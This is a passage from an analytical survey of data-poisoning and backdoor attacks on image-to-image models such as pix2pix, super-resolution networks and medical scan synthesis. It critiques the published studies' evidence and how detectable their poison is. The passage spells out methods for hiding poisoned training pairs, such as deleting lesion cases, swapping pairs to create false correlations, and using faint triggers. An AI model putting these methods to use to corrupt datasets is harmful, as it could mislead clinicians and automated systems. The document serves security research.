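A tumour is usually visible in both FLAIR and T1 images, which limits what an attacker can do by choosing which pairs to include. The attacker can do more when the source image is consistent with several different targets. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can invent features uncorrelated with its input. They say such errors "must be expected" if a patient has a disease that was absent from training.

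Suppose a model predicts PET scans, which show how much glucose the brain is using, from MRI scans. In 100 of its training pairs, the MRI scans look alike, but 60 of the PET scans show an area of low glucose use and 40 look normal. L1 loss favours the majority, so the model would show low use. If an attacker deletes 30 of the 60 abnormal pairs, normal pairs outnumber abnormal ones 40 to 30, and the model would show a normal brain. Every remaining pair is genuine, and 30 still show the abnormality.

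A similar omission can be useful in medicine. Flaus, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Deep‐learning predicted PET can be subtracted from the true clinical fluorodeoxyglucose PET*, trained a model derived from pix2pix on MRI and PET scans of healthy adults only. They then used the MRI scans of 20 people with epilepsy to predict what each person's PET scan would look like without the disease. They subtracted this prediction from the real scan to look for areas where the brain used too little glucose.

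In 12 of the 20 patients, the method picked out the region that surgeons later removed. A standard statistical comparison with healthy brains found it in 7, and experts who examined the real scans by eye found it in 17. The method succeeded in 4 of the 8 patients whose MRI looked normal and in 8 of the other 12.

The model did very well on healthy people who were not in its training data, with an average PSNR of 35.1 decibels and an SSIM of 0.991. Someone who used it to replace real PET scans and tested it only on healthy volunteers would have no warning that it could leave out signs of epilepsy. The study is still indirect evidence about selection, because Flaus and colleagues did not train a second model that included patients, and it is unclear how many of the abnormalities such a model would have reproduced. The subtraction also flagged an average of 2.2 false areas.

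A model can render lesions badly even when its training data contains many of them, so an investigator who finds missing or faint lesions can't assume that someone removed them from the data. Yoshimoto (2026), in *Lesion-Gated Hybrid Synthesis for Virtual Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI*, used scans from patients who all had confirmed cancer to train models to predict how a breast scan would look after an injection of contrast dye. Pix2PixHD, a high-resolution successor to pix2pix, had the best visual similarity score of any single model. But its SSIM within the tumour was 0.424, against 0.560 for a plain U-Net, partly because the generator's limited output range cut off the brightest pixels, which were concentrated in tumours.

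Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion*, found that newer diffusion models also struggle with tumours unlike anything in their training data. Generating the unfamiliar region separately reduced misdiagnoses by 40% on medical images. The 2021 review of cancer imaging suggests adding a loss that compares the output with the target inside an outlined tumour. This could help when tumours are rare in the training data, but not if an attacker has removed them all, because there would be none to outline.

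Some safety checks may also miss the most likely effect of deleting tumour pairs, which is that the model leaves out real lesions. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) recommends a definition of hallucination that covers invented abnormalities but classes omitted lesions as general errors. A hospital that counted only hallucinations in this sense would overlook those omissions.

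### Changing which features occur together

Deleting tumour scans makes tumours less common in the dataset, which a simple count could reveal. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe an attack that avoids this by changing how often two features appear in the same image while keeping each feature as common as before.

One of their examples uses CelebA, a dataset of labelled celebrity photographs. The attacker wants to link high cheekbones with being male. The table shows the dataset scaled to 100 photographs, before and after the largest possible change.

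| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women without high cheekbones | 26 | 55 |
| Men without high cheekbones | 29 | 0 |
| Women with high cheekbones | 32 | 3 |
| Men with high cheekbones | 13 | 42 |
| **Everyone with high cheekbones** | **45** | **45** |
| **All men** | **42** | **42** |

The attacker swaps 29 men without high cheekbones for 29 women without them, then swaps 29 women with high cheekbones for 29 men with them. The numbers of men, women and people with high cheekbones stay the same, but every man now has high cheekbones.

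Call the four shares *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in the order of the table, so that they add up to 1. The correlation between the two features is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the features are unrelated. If the attacker moves a share ε in each direction, *a* and *d* rise by ε while *b* and *c* fall by ε. Everything under the square root is a total for one feature and stays the same. The top of the fraction rises by exactly ε, because

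$$(a+\varepsilon)(d+\varepsilon)-(b-\varepsilon)(c-\varepsilon)=ad-bc+\varepsilon(a+b+c+d)$$

In the example, the correlation starts at about −0.24. Moving about 6 photographs in each direction brings it to zero, and moving all 29 brings it to about 0.94.

Mohus and colleagues took the replacements from genuine photographs held out of the training set, so they didn't need to edit any images. The supply of such photographs limits the attack. The largest change would replace 70,170 photographs, or 58% of the training set, but the held-out set they describe is only 20% of the whole dataset, or about 40,500 photographs. Only about 5,300 of those would be men with high cheekbones, and the attack needs 35,085. Each would have to appear six or seven times, and a search for duplicates would find the copies.

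Mohus and colleagues used two generators, a GAN called Diffusion-StyleGAN and a diffusion model called DDPM-IP, with photographs of faces and food. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each combination of generator and image type, and used classifiers to identify the features in the outputs.

| Generator | Linked features | MCC, clean models | MCC, poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
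| GAN | Open mouth, lipstick | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| GAN | High cheekbones, male | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| GAN | Vanilla, baking soda | 0.000 | 0.275 |
| GAN | Olive oil, eggs | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Diffusion | Open mouth, lipstick | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| Diffusion | High cheekbones, male | −0.063 | 0.161 |

All six changes were statistically significant, although the one for olive oil and eggs was small. In a separate test on open mouths and lipstick, the effect was significant when the attacker controlled 10% of the training data, but not at 5%. This attack needed far more data than the 250 documents that poisoned a language model, probably because a link between two common features has to outweigh many ordinary examples.

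The evidence that the attack is hard to notice is less convincing. The attack keeps the totals in the training data fixed by design, and Mohus and colleagues found no significant change in how often each feature appeared in the outputs. But those frequencies varied widely between models. In one set of 20 GANs, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%, so a test with ten models on each side could have missed a sizeable shift.

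They also compared the outputs with the training images using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score of how similar two collections of images are. They describe the clean and poisoned models' scores as nearly identical, but their own tests found a significant difference in three of the four GAN experiments. Poisoning made the score worse in two and better in one. They reasonably reply that a real victim would have no clean models for comparison. They judged for themselves that the outputs were visually indistinguishable and did not run a study with viewers.

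### Carrying the method over to pairs

Both generators made pictures from random noise, so no input determined which features an output should contain. A paired model has a source image to follow. If the source clearly shows a man without high cheekbones, L1 loss does not push the model to change his face, even if the training data links being male with having high cheekbones.

The method could matter more if it linked a feature visible in the source image to one visible only in the target. Suppose a staining model has to predict the cancer marker HER2 from ordinary tissue slides, which come from two scanners with slightly different colours. Each scanner has supplied 50 HER2-positive and 50 HER2-negative pairs. An attacker swaps in other genuine pairs until the first scanner has 80 positive and 20 negative, and the second has 20 positive and 80 negative. There are still 100 pairs from each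 scanner and 100 of each result.

If the tissue gave no clue to HER2, L1 loss would now favour a positive stain for slides from the first scanner and a negative one for slides from the second. In practice, tissue gives some clues, so the model's output would depend on both the tissue and the colours the scanner produces. Nobody appears to have tried this on a paired GAN, so the number of swaps it would take is unknown.

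Mohus and colleagues consider the traffic-light attack by Ding and colleagues impractical when an attacker can't obtain matching clean and altered images. Selecting pairs avoids that problem but requires a surplus of genuine pairs, and paired datasets are often small. A dataset's publisher is in the best position to have a surplus. The publisher could collect several thousand pairs and release only those that support the false link, and users would have no record of the pairs left out.

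A direct test would be to train pix2pix on several equal-sized selections of pairs from one large collection, then check whether lesions in the test sources survived in the outputs. It would also need several training runs per selection, because the GANs trained by Mohus and colleagues varied so much between runs.

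## Hidden triggers and altered targets that resemble the originals

An attacker who only chooses among genuine pairs leaves no false image to find but has little control over the output. Several research groups have tried to control the output and avoid notice by making their alterations hard to see. In a backdoor attack, the trigger in the source image, the change to the training target, and the output the attacker gets can each be hidden or obvious.

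Someone who checks a dataset can see the sources and targets, but no outputs exist yet. A user of the finished model sees its inputs and outputs but usually not the training pairs. If other software reads the outputs, nobody may look at them. In the triggered traffic-light attack by Ding and colleagues, the cartoon pattern was clearly visible, but the green light looked like part of an ordinary street.

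An attacker can make the trigger fainter without changing anything else, but changing the target also changes the output, because the model learns to copy the target. To make the model produce an unrelated picture, the attacker has to put that picture among the targets, where an inspector could find it. If the attacker changes the targets only slightly, the output should also change only slightly.

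### Faint triggers with an obvious output

In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained five networks to remove noise from photographs or enlarge them, but to return the same very conspicuous output, a picture of a bug, whenever the input contained a faint pattern. Jiang and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.

One of the five was ESRGAN, a super-resolution model that normally trains against a discriminator. When it enlarged images containing the trigger, its output matched the bug picture with an SSIM of about 0.99. On ordinary images it scored 0.87, the same as a clean model.

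This experiment is weaker evidence about paired GANs than it seems. Jiang and colleagues write that image-to-image networks have no generator or discriminator, and the training loss they use contains only squared differences. They appear to have trained ESRGAN's generator alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a discriminator would have helped or hindered the attack.

They also found that a trigger people can easily see may be hard for a model to learn. When they replaced the faint pattern with a square in the corner of the image, the SSIM between ESRGAN's enlarged output and the bug picture was at most 0.36.

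In this study the attacker trains the model and offers it for download, whereas *BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only publish a dataset. It examines a form of super-resolution in which the model receives a small image and a separate reference photograph, from which it takes fine texture. The attacker puts the trigger in the reference photograph, which Yang and colleagues expect users to examine less closely, and leaves the small image unchanged. The attacker also replaces the target in every poisoned pair with the same unrelated picture.

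Yang and colleagues poisoned 20% of 11,871 training pairs and tried six triggers on two models. The most effective trigger on the MASA-SR model was a photographic filter. The output matched the attacker's picture with an SSIM of about 0.95 on all three test sets, and PSNR on ordinary images fell by 0.6 to 1.2 decibels.

The attack mostly failed on the other model, TTSR, whose output never matched the picture with an SSIM above 0.40. It also damaged TTSR's normal work, lowering PSNR on a test set of comics from 35.1 decibels to between 25.5 and 31.3, depending on the trigger. This contradicts the general claim in *BadRefSR* that a compromised network performs normally on clean images.

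A slight colour shift failed as a trigger on MASA-SR. Yang and colleagues suggest it failed because training randomly varies the colour and brightness of images. A colour shift would then be an unreliable cue, since clean pairs could show a similar shift with a normal target.

About 2,370 of the poisoned pairs would have the same target image, no matter how faint the trigger was. Anyone who scrolled through the targets would soon notice the repetition.

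The ControlNet attack by Lapid and Dubin has a similar weakness, because it pairs each triggered source with a fixed explicit picture. But it needed far fewer altered pairs. Lapid and Dubin fine-tuned each model on 1,000 images, so a poisoning rate of 1% means about ten pairs. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with two versions of Stable Diffusion, the underlying model.

| Images and model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
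|---|---|---|---|
| Varied objects, version 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| Varied objects, version 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces, version 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Celebrity faces, version 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Lapid and Dubin counted an output as a success if one network classified it as explicit and another rated it as similar enough to a reference image. For faces with version 2, success fell from 98% to 74% when they poisoned more pairs. Each figure comes from 100 test images, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Differences between training runs may explain it, but they don't report repeated runs.

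The trigger was the researchers' company logo, which covered 10% of the image. They describe it as imperceptible, but it remains clear in their own examples of the source images that ControlNet receives. These are edge maps, line drawings that software makes from photographs. A faint logo can be hard to see in the photographs themselves.

### Targets that stay close to the originals

A replaced target is easy to spot, so *BadSR* changes each poisoned target only slightly. The altered target still looks like the original to a person, but the features a neural network extracts from it resemble those of a picture the attacker has chosen. The attacker also adds a faint trigger to the source. A model trained on such pairs should reproduce those features when the trigger is present.

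The researchers altered 10% of the pairs and attacked five super-resolution models. The table shows the attack's range of success across three test sets, followed by two measures of how much it harmed the models' performance on ordinary images. The last column shows how much accuracy ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, lost when it classified the models' outputs.

| Model | Attack success | Loss of PSNR on ordinary images | Loss of classifier accuracy on ordinary images |
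|---|---|---|---|
| RCAN | 87–90% | 0.06 dB | 2.6 points |
| EDSR | 87–88% | 0.18 dB | 1.8 points |
| ESRGAN | 85–89% | 0.05 dB | 4.1 points |
| LIIF | 84–87% | 0.17 dB | 2.6 points |
| SwinIR | 81–85% | 0.07 dB | 2.1 points |

Of the five models, ESRGAN had the smallest drop in PSNR but the largest drop in classifier accuracy on its ordinary outputs, relative to a clean model. The two columns come from different image collections, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone who checked only PSNR would have rated ESRGAN the least damaged.

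ESRGAN is also the closest of the five to pix2pix, because it learns from matched pairs and normally has a discriminator, though that discriminator doesn't receive the source image. The researchers describe the training loss only in terms of squared differences and don't say whether they kept ESRGAN's adversarial loss. As with the bug picture, the result may come from a GAN's generator trained without its discriminator.

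The researchers prepared the poison on a substitute model with the same design as ESRGAN's generator, so in the ESRGAN test the attacker had in effect guessed the victim's model correctly. This seems to have made little difference, since the attack worked about as well on RCAN and EDSR.

These success rates come from a separate ResNet-50 classifier that the researchers trained to detect the attacker's picture in an output. It was right for 92.4% of its test images. The researchers acknowledge that the models produced only features of the picture, not the complete picture. The link between target and output would predict this, because no training target contained the complete picture either. A success rate of 87% therefore means that the classifier detected traces of the picture in 87% of outputs, which is a much weaker result than the near-perfect copies of the bug.

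The researchers varied the poisoning rate on LIIF, which isn't a GAN, and compared pairs chosen for their influence on training with pairs chosen at random.

| Poisoning rate | Success, influential pairs | Success, random pairs | SSIM on ordinary images, influential pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 50% | 0.819 |
| 10% | 86% | 80% | 0.812 |
| 20% | 91% | 88% | 0.799 |
| 30% | 92% | 90% | 0.764 |

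Most of the attack's gain came by a poisoning rate of 10%. Beyond that, more poison strengthened the attack little and increasingly damaged ordinary images. The choice of which pairs to poison mattered most when few were poisoned. An outsider who slipped pairs into a public dataset without knowing which ones were influential would get results closer to those in the random column.

Small differences in SSIM here may be due to chance. A clean LIIF model scored 0.822 on ordinary images, but the model with 5% random poison scored 0.853. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the model, so the difference probably comes from variation between training runs or some difference in the test.

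### How visible the altered targets are

The poisoned targets had an average SSIM of 0.69 and PSNR of 29.0 decibels when compared with their originals. Replacing the whole target, as in *I2I Backdoor*, gave 0.10 and 5.3 decibels. The altered targets are therefore much closer to the originals than replacements would be. The researchers describe them as almost identical to the originals, but an SSIM of 0.69 is well below the 1.0 for identical images.

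A PSNR of 29.0 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 9 grey levels out of 255. If that error were spread evenly as grain, it would often be visible in a clear sky but easy to miss in leaves or gravel.

Clean ESRGAN's outputs scored 28.7 decibels against the true images, almost the same as the poisoned targets, but their SSIM was higher, at 0.82. The poisoned targets were therefore less like the originals in local structure than images ESRGAN had reconstructed from much smaller ones. This may be because super-resolution makes most of its errors in fine detail, while the attack may also disturb smooth areas, where SSIM is sensitive to small changes.

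Whether a person notices an alteration also depends on what other images they see. A grainy sky might stand out next to the original, but a person cleaning a dataset sees only the altered version, among thousands of photographs that may also be grainy.

The researchers also tested larger changes to the targets. At the largest setting, SSIM fell to 0.34 while success on LIIF rose only from 86% to 89%, so the attacker had little reason to make the changes more visible. Surprisingly, success depended little on how strongly the attacker's picture was present in the targets.

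The trigger in *BadSR* is a pattern designed to make super-resolution models perform badly, so it might spoil a clean model's output too. The classifier may therefore have been responding partly to damage that didn't depend on the poisoning. Running triggered images through a clean model would have tested this, but the researchers report no such comparison.

Another of their results makes this explanation less likely. When they combined the altered targets with a plain patch as the trigger, the attack still succeeded on 81 to 86% of images with ESRGAN, and a small patch shouldn't spoil the whole output of a clean model. But the researchers don't describe the classifier's training images, so it is hard to rule out that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the trigger.

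None of the studies in this section asked viewers whether they could see the triggers, the altered targets or the changes in the outputs. *BadSR* relied on SSIM, PSNR and its own example pictures. Jiang and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them. A lower score is supposed to mean that people would find the images more alike.

The results from Jiang and colleagues show why LPIPS is a poor substitute for human viewers. Of seven triggers, the square in the corner had the lowest LPIPS score, meaning the least noticeable change, although it was 16 pixels wide in an image 128 pixels wide and a person would probably notice it first. On one test set it scored 0.004, against 0.034 for the faint pattern spread over the image. Jiang and colleagues suggest that LPIPS may be less sensitive to small local changes that have no meaning.

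### Outputs that look normal or merely poor

A model's output can escape notice even when the target it was trained on would stand out. In *AS-FIBA*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2024) attacked models that restore blurred or damaged photographs of faces. They argued that a conspicuous output would expose the attack, so they trained the models to return a blurry face when a faint trigger was present. A user would probably conclude that the photograph was too damaged to restore.

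The same change would be easier to see in the training data. The targets are meant to show the model what a restored face looks like, so a blurry one would stand out among the sharp ones. The attack is hardest to notice for a user who downloads the finished model.

Song and colleagues counted an attack as successful if, by LPIPS, the output was closer to a blurred copy of the input than to a clean model's restoration. They tested six models, three of them based on GANs, on three sets of faces. The attack worked on 81 to 96% of images with HiFaceGAN and almost 100% with GFP-GAN. With GPEN it worked on 56%, 16% and 0.1% of images in the three sets, so success on one GAN-based model doesn't guarantee success on another. Song and colleagues describe GPEN as the most robust of the six models but don't establish why.

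An attacker can make the output look normal to people but still cause an error in software that reads it. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained noise-removal models to add a faint pattern to the cleaned photograph whenever the trigger was present. They designed the pattern to mislead one image classifier and tested it on three others. With ESRGAN as the noise-removal model, the attack succeeded on 73 to 81% of triggered images. The three classifiers were already wrong on 30 to 37% of ordinary images, so the attack may not have caused all the errors on triggered images.

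*The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid, 2026) describes AdvSR, an attack that needs no trigger. It makes a super-resolution model produce images of warplanes that a classifier labels as tractor trailers. The source images are normal, and the training targets are the true photographs. The attack is in the training loss, which rewards the model for matching the photograph and for leading the classifier to the wrong label for warplanes and the correct label for every other kind of vehicle.

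The first test covered three models and used a classifier that recognised five kinds of object. The classifier labelled 68 to 82% of warplanes as tractor trailers after the poisoned models enlarged the images, compared with 4% after a clean model did. Each percentage comes from 50 images. The attack was best hidden with SwinIR, where it worked on 80% of warplanes, but SSIM stayed at 0.85, PSNR rose slightly, and a person inspecting the enlarged picture would still see a plane.

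The attack was much less effective, and easier to see, with a classifier that recognised 20 kinds of object. The classifier labelled only 14 to 26% of warplanes as tractor trailers, although it mislabelled 34 to 60% of them in total. PSNR fell by 2.7 to 6.5 decibels, and the outputs had visible artefacts and distorted colours. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues tested three models, none of them a GAN, and tested each only against the classifier it had trained with, so they don't know whether the attack would mislead a different classifier.

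In the traffic light example, a driver looking at the altered street scene would see a green light, and the car's software would also detect green. With an attack on a classifier such as AdvSR, a person would interpret the picture differently from the software, so they might notice the error if they compared the picture with the label.

### Which of these attacks are data poisoning

In the strict sense, a data-poisoning attacker can change the training set but cannot control how the victim trains the model. The table shows which of the six studies meet this definition and compares what each attack hides.

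| Study | Trigger | Altered target | Output | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Mostly faint, in the reference image | Unrelated picture | Unrelated picture, on one of two models | Dataset |
| *BadSR* | Faint | Close to the original | Traces of the attacker's picture | Dataset |
| Lapid and Dubin | Logo, clear in the edge map | Explicit picture | Explicit picture | Dataset, with some influence on training |
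| Jiang and colleagues, main attack | Faint | Picture of a bug | Picture of a bug | Training |
| Song and colleagues | Faint | Blurry face | Blurry face | Training |
| Duba-Sullivan and colleagues | None | None | Looks nearly normal in the best case, but misleads a classifier | Training |

*BadRefSR* and *BadSR* pass the test, since both assume that a victim downloads a poisoned dataset and trains on it.

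The ControlNet attack is harder to classify. Lapid and Dubin altered only the pairs and kept the standard loss, which is data poisoning. However, they stopped training early if the attack succeeded on all 50 validation images, a rule that a victim unaware of the attack couldn't use. Lapid and Dubin also expected most users to download a finished ControlNet model, in which case the attacker could control the training as well.

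Jiang et al. and Song et al. also used altered pairs, but their attackers set those pairs' weight in the loss as well. In NIST's terms, both attacks are model poisoning. An attacker could put the same pairs into a public dataset but would not control their weight, and neither study shows how well the attack would then work.

AdvSR is a purer case of model poisoning. The attacker adds a classifier to the training loss, and the false labels affect the model only through that classifier. A victim who trained an ordinary super-resolution model on the same photographs would get an ordinary model. Checking the image pairs would therefore reveal nothing, so *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026), by the same researchers, examines the trained models instead.

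## Why a false output can look correct

Ding and colleagues describe their traffic-light attack as hard to detect both during training and in use, but they did not test this on viewers. The expectation that people would miss the change rests on five premises:

1. The viewer does not have the true target.
2. Training rewards outputs that resemble the targets, some of which now show the false version.
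3. The change is small and could really occur in the scene.
4. The viewer does not know where to look.
5. The model's average quality scores barely move.

The premise about scores concerns someone who tests the model, and the other premises concern someone who looks at a picture. Each premise holds in some situations but not others.

### What the viewer can compare

People usually lack the true target because they use the model in place of it. A driver whose camera lens is dry does not need rain removal, and a laboratory that has already stained a tissue sample does not need software to imitate the stain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*, point out that no real stain would be available for comparison once such software was in routine use. Developers can compare some outputs with true targets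 because they keep some targets for testing.

A viewer without the target may still have the input. The table describes four viewing conditions and applies them to two false outputs.

| What the viewer has | Red light turned green | Structure invented in a scan made from another type of scan |
|---|---|---|
| Output alone | Looks like an ordinary green light, unless something else in the scene contradicts it | Can look like real anatomy |
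| Output beside the input | Visible, unless a raindrop covers the light | May be impossible to detect, because the input can fit both versions |
| Output beside the true target | Visible | Visible to someone who knows how to read the scan |
| Any of these, with a warning that something may be false | Prompts the viewer to check the light | Prompts a search, but cannot supply missing evidence |

The true target here is a picture of the real scene. A target from the poisoned dataset would also show a green light, so the output would seem correct when compared with it.

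Ding and colleagues illustrate their attack by showing the rainy input beside the output, and they tell readers in the caption to look at the rightmost light. A driver who sees only the cleaned image has no input to compare it with and no warning to check the light.

Researchers classify false details in restored images, or hallucinations, in two ways. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) separate details that look wrong in the output alone from plausible ones that a viewer can identify only by comparing the output with the true image. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether the detail contradicts the input. Neither group studied poisoned models, but both distinctions apply to the green light. It is plausible by itself but contradicts the input, so a viewer could catch it by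 checking the input, without the true target.

Some false details do not contradict the input at all. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, explain when this can happen. Let *x* be the true picture, *f(x)* the input it would produce without noise, and *e* the noise, whose size is always below some limit ε. The actual input is

$$y=f(x)+e,\qquad \lVert e\rVert<\varepsilon$$

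A false version *x′* fits the same input if *f(x′)* is also within ε of *y*. It follows that both versions can fit only if

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert<2\varepsilon$$

A false output can look correct only if the detail it changes is almost invisible in the input. Changing a traffic light from red to green alters its pixels far more than camera noise would, so only one colour fits a clear photograph. If a large raindrop hides the light, both colours may fit.

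As with the hidden light, an input scan may not show whether the output is correct. In the earlier example of predicting PET from MRI, an area of low glucose use may leave no trace in the MRI scan, and a doctor comparing the two images then couldn't tell whether the area was real. FLAIR and T1 scans share more information about brain tumours, so a doctor might be able to spot a false one by checking the input, although some of the added tumours were hard to see and Cohen and colleagues marked them with arrows.

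Iagaru and colleagues derive their main results for models whose outputs always fit their inputs. A poisoned model need not meet that condition. The rain-removal model learned to produce outputs that contradict its inputs, and nothing in its training penalised this on the poisoned pairs.

### How training makes the false version look real

If the poisoned targets contain sharp, well-lit green lights, the L1 loss and the discriminator both train the model to draw such lights. A false light can then look as real as the road and the trees, because the model learned to draw all of them in the same way.

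This premise depends on how realistic the attacker's target images are. If the attacker pasted in a light crudely, the model would learn to produce crude lights, and a model trained with squared loss might still produce the muddy mixture of red and green described earlier.

A change to a model can also make its outputs more faithful but less realistic. Jin and colleagues modified a diffusion model that filled in a missing square in photographs of faces. PSNR rose from 19.7 to 20.4 decibels, so the results were closer to the true faces, but their FID against real photographs worsened from 45.4 to 50.4. Someone who chose between the two versions by FID would have picked the less accurate one.

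Many false outputs look wrong, but some contain errors that look realistic. Huang and colleagues studied software that imitates tissue stains, and they distinguish unrealistic errors, such as blurred areas, apparent folds and odd colours, from realistic ones, such as added or missing cells. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (2024) makes a similar distinction. An expert would normally notice the unrealistic errors, but pathologists who did not have the real stain accepted some images in which cell nuclei were missing. Huang and colleagues produced their false images by stopping a paired GAN's training too early. Their work shows that a GAN trained on matched images can make convincing errors, but it does not show how often poisoning would cause them.

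### Small changes and where people look

Some attacks make a large change to the output. Jiang and colleagues built a backdoor that returns a picture of a bug in place of the photograph, and Yang and colleagues trained super-resolution models to return one unrelated photograph. A user would notice either result at once, even without seeing the input or target or being warned. These attacks could go unnoticed only if no one looked at the output, or if the trigger never appeared while someone was looking.

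Jiang and colleagues mention that an attacker could make the model add noise or return a low-resolution image, which a user might blame on the camera.

A small change can also be unconvincing. In most countries, the red lamp is at the top of a vertical traffic light, so a model that only recoloured that lamp would produce a green light in the wrong position. The rest of the scene might also contradict the change, for example if the cars ahead had stopped and people were crossing. Pasting in a normal traffic light showing green would fix the position, but the rest of the scene could still contradict it.

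Drivers know where to look for a traffic light, so inattention does not explain why they would miss a false one. But if they see only the output and it shows a normal green light, looking directly at it does not help them. Inattention is a more plausible explanation for a tissue image with hundreds of cells, where a pathologist may have no reason to count the nuclei in one area.

Ding and colleagues applied the same idea to people who check the training data. They reasoned that someone glancing at a picture takes in only its most noticeable parts, and that a checker does not know which kind of object to look for. So they used a neural network to predict where people would look, and placed the altered traffic lights and signs where it predicted little attention. They favoured busy pictures because an added object stands out against a plain background.

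For rain removal, the concealed attack added one false light to each of 10% of the pairs, while the original attack added five to each of 6.25%. The concealed attack therefore used about a third as many false lights. Its shift towards the false light was almost the same as the original's by SSIM (64% compared with 66%) but smaller by PSNR (39% compared with 53%). The two attacks are not strictly comparable, because the concealed one targeted only lights in a particular location, such as one junction.

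Ding and colleagues did not ask any inspectors to look for the altered objects. They assume that viewers glance only briefly at each picture, but someone paid to check a dataset might search each one methodically or compare the source with the target, so the network's predictions are weak evidence of what such a person would find.

The placement also hides the object only in the training pairs. When the model is in use, the false green light appears wherever the real red light was, which is normally easy for drivers to see.

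### Why average scores barely move

A developer who has true targets can detect a false change in principle, but an average score may conceal it. Suppose a model's output for a 256 by 256 image has a PSNR of 30 decibels, and an 8 by 8 area is then wrong by 150 levels in every colour channel. The mean squared error starts at

$$\frac{255^2}{10^{30/10}}\approx 65.0$$

The false area has 64 of the image's 65,536 pixels and adds

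$$\frac{64\times150^2}{65{,}536}\approx 22.0$$

The new PSNR is

$$10\cdot\log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{65.0+22.0}\right)\approx 28.7\text{ dB}$$

The PSNR of this image falls by about 1.3 decibels. If only one test image in 100 has the error, the average over the test set falls by about 0.013 decibels, which few developers would investigate. Within the false area, PSNR is only about 4.6 decibels, so anyone who scored the image in small patches would easily see the error.

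The drop in PSNR depends on the size of the image and how good the model was before. In a 1,024 by 1,024 image, the same 8 by 8 error would lower PSNR by only 0.09 decibels. If the smaller image had started at 40 decibels, its PSNR would fall by 6.4 decibels because it would have little other error to mask the false area.

Kim and colleagues tested this weakness. They used a diffusion model to reconstruct 1,450 brain scans and made further versions with one to three false patches, each 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 256 by 256 image. They measured how well various scores separated the false versions from the ordinary reconstructions, with the true scans available for comparison. The results below are AUC values, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

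| Score | False detail contradicts the input | False detail fits the input |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| SHAFE, three versions | 0.76–0.82 | 0.72–0.75 |

An AUC of 0.40 means SSIM tended to rate the false images slightly higher than the ordinary ones. SHAFE, the researchers' own score, gives the most weight to the worst patches. Its better results support the explanation that averaging hides small errors, but they don't prove it, because SHAFE also compares neural network features instead of raw pixels.

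These patches came from a diffusion model that the researchers deliberately steered away from the truth. Huang and colleagues found similar evidence with a paired GAN. The PSNR and mean squared error of their good and bad staining models overlapped heavily, even when measured against the real stain.

Poisoning can still damage ordinary outputs enough to lower their average score. One trigger that Yang and colleagues tested slightly warped the reference photograph. After they poisoned MASA-SR with it, the model's PSNR on untriggered images fell.

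| Test set | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday events | 25.9 dB | 24.8 dB |
| City scenes | 25.4 dB | 18.6 dB |
| Comics | 29.1 dB | 15.4 dB |

The fall on comics means the squared error grew to more than 23 times its original size. A developer who tested the model only on everyday events would have seen a drop of about one decibel and might have accepted it. How much the scores fall can therefore depend on which images the developer tests.

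### Whether a poisoned output can look better

Faisal and Jhuma (2025) claim in *VagueGAN* that poisoned outputs can look better than clean ones. They call this "beauty as stealth" because an attractive picture gives people less reason to suspect an attack.

Their system adds a third network to a GAN. This network puts a faint pattern on the training image in 30% of the training steps. After training, software extracts the edges from the GAN's output, and Stable Diffusion uses them with a written prompt to generate the final picture. Besides the poison, the clean and poisoned versions differed in training length (10,000 rounds versus 1,500) and in how the researchers extracted the edges.

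Either difference could explain why the poisoned pictures looked sharper. Stable Diffusion also receives little from the GAN except its edges, so the colours, lighting and texture of the final picture come mostly from Stable Diffusion and the prompt. Faisal and Jhuma base their claim on a few examples that they judged themselves, and they report no quality scores or viewer ratings for the two versions.

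The evidence that the poisoning worked is also thin. The paper describes tests on two standard datasets, but its analysis concerns a GAN trained on a single image. Adding a small square to the input as a trigger changed that part of the output by an average of 0.0236 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 3 grey levels out of 255. A clean image-to-image GAN might also respond to the square, but the paper reports no comparison with one.

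They also tried a detector that flagged the most unusual 10% of training samples. It found 10.5% of the poisoned samples, and 30% of those it flagged were poisoned. Flagging samples at random would have given nearly the same figures, since 30% of the data was poisoned. The detector may have failed because the poison was well hidden or because it had little effect.

Kim and colleagues give examples in which a sharp image with false details scored better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than a slightly blurred but correct one. A poisoned model's outputs could plausibly score better for the same reason if the attacker's targets were sharper than the genuine ones, but *VagueGAN* does not test this.

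### Information that viewers cannot see

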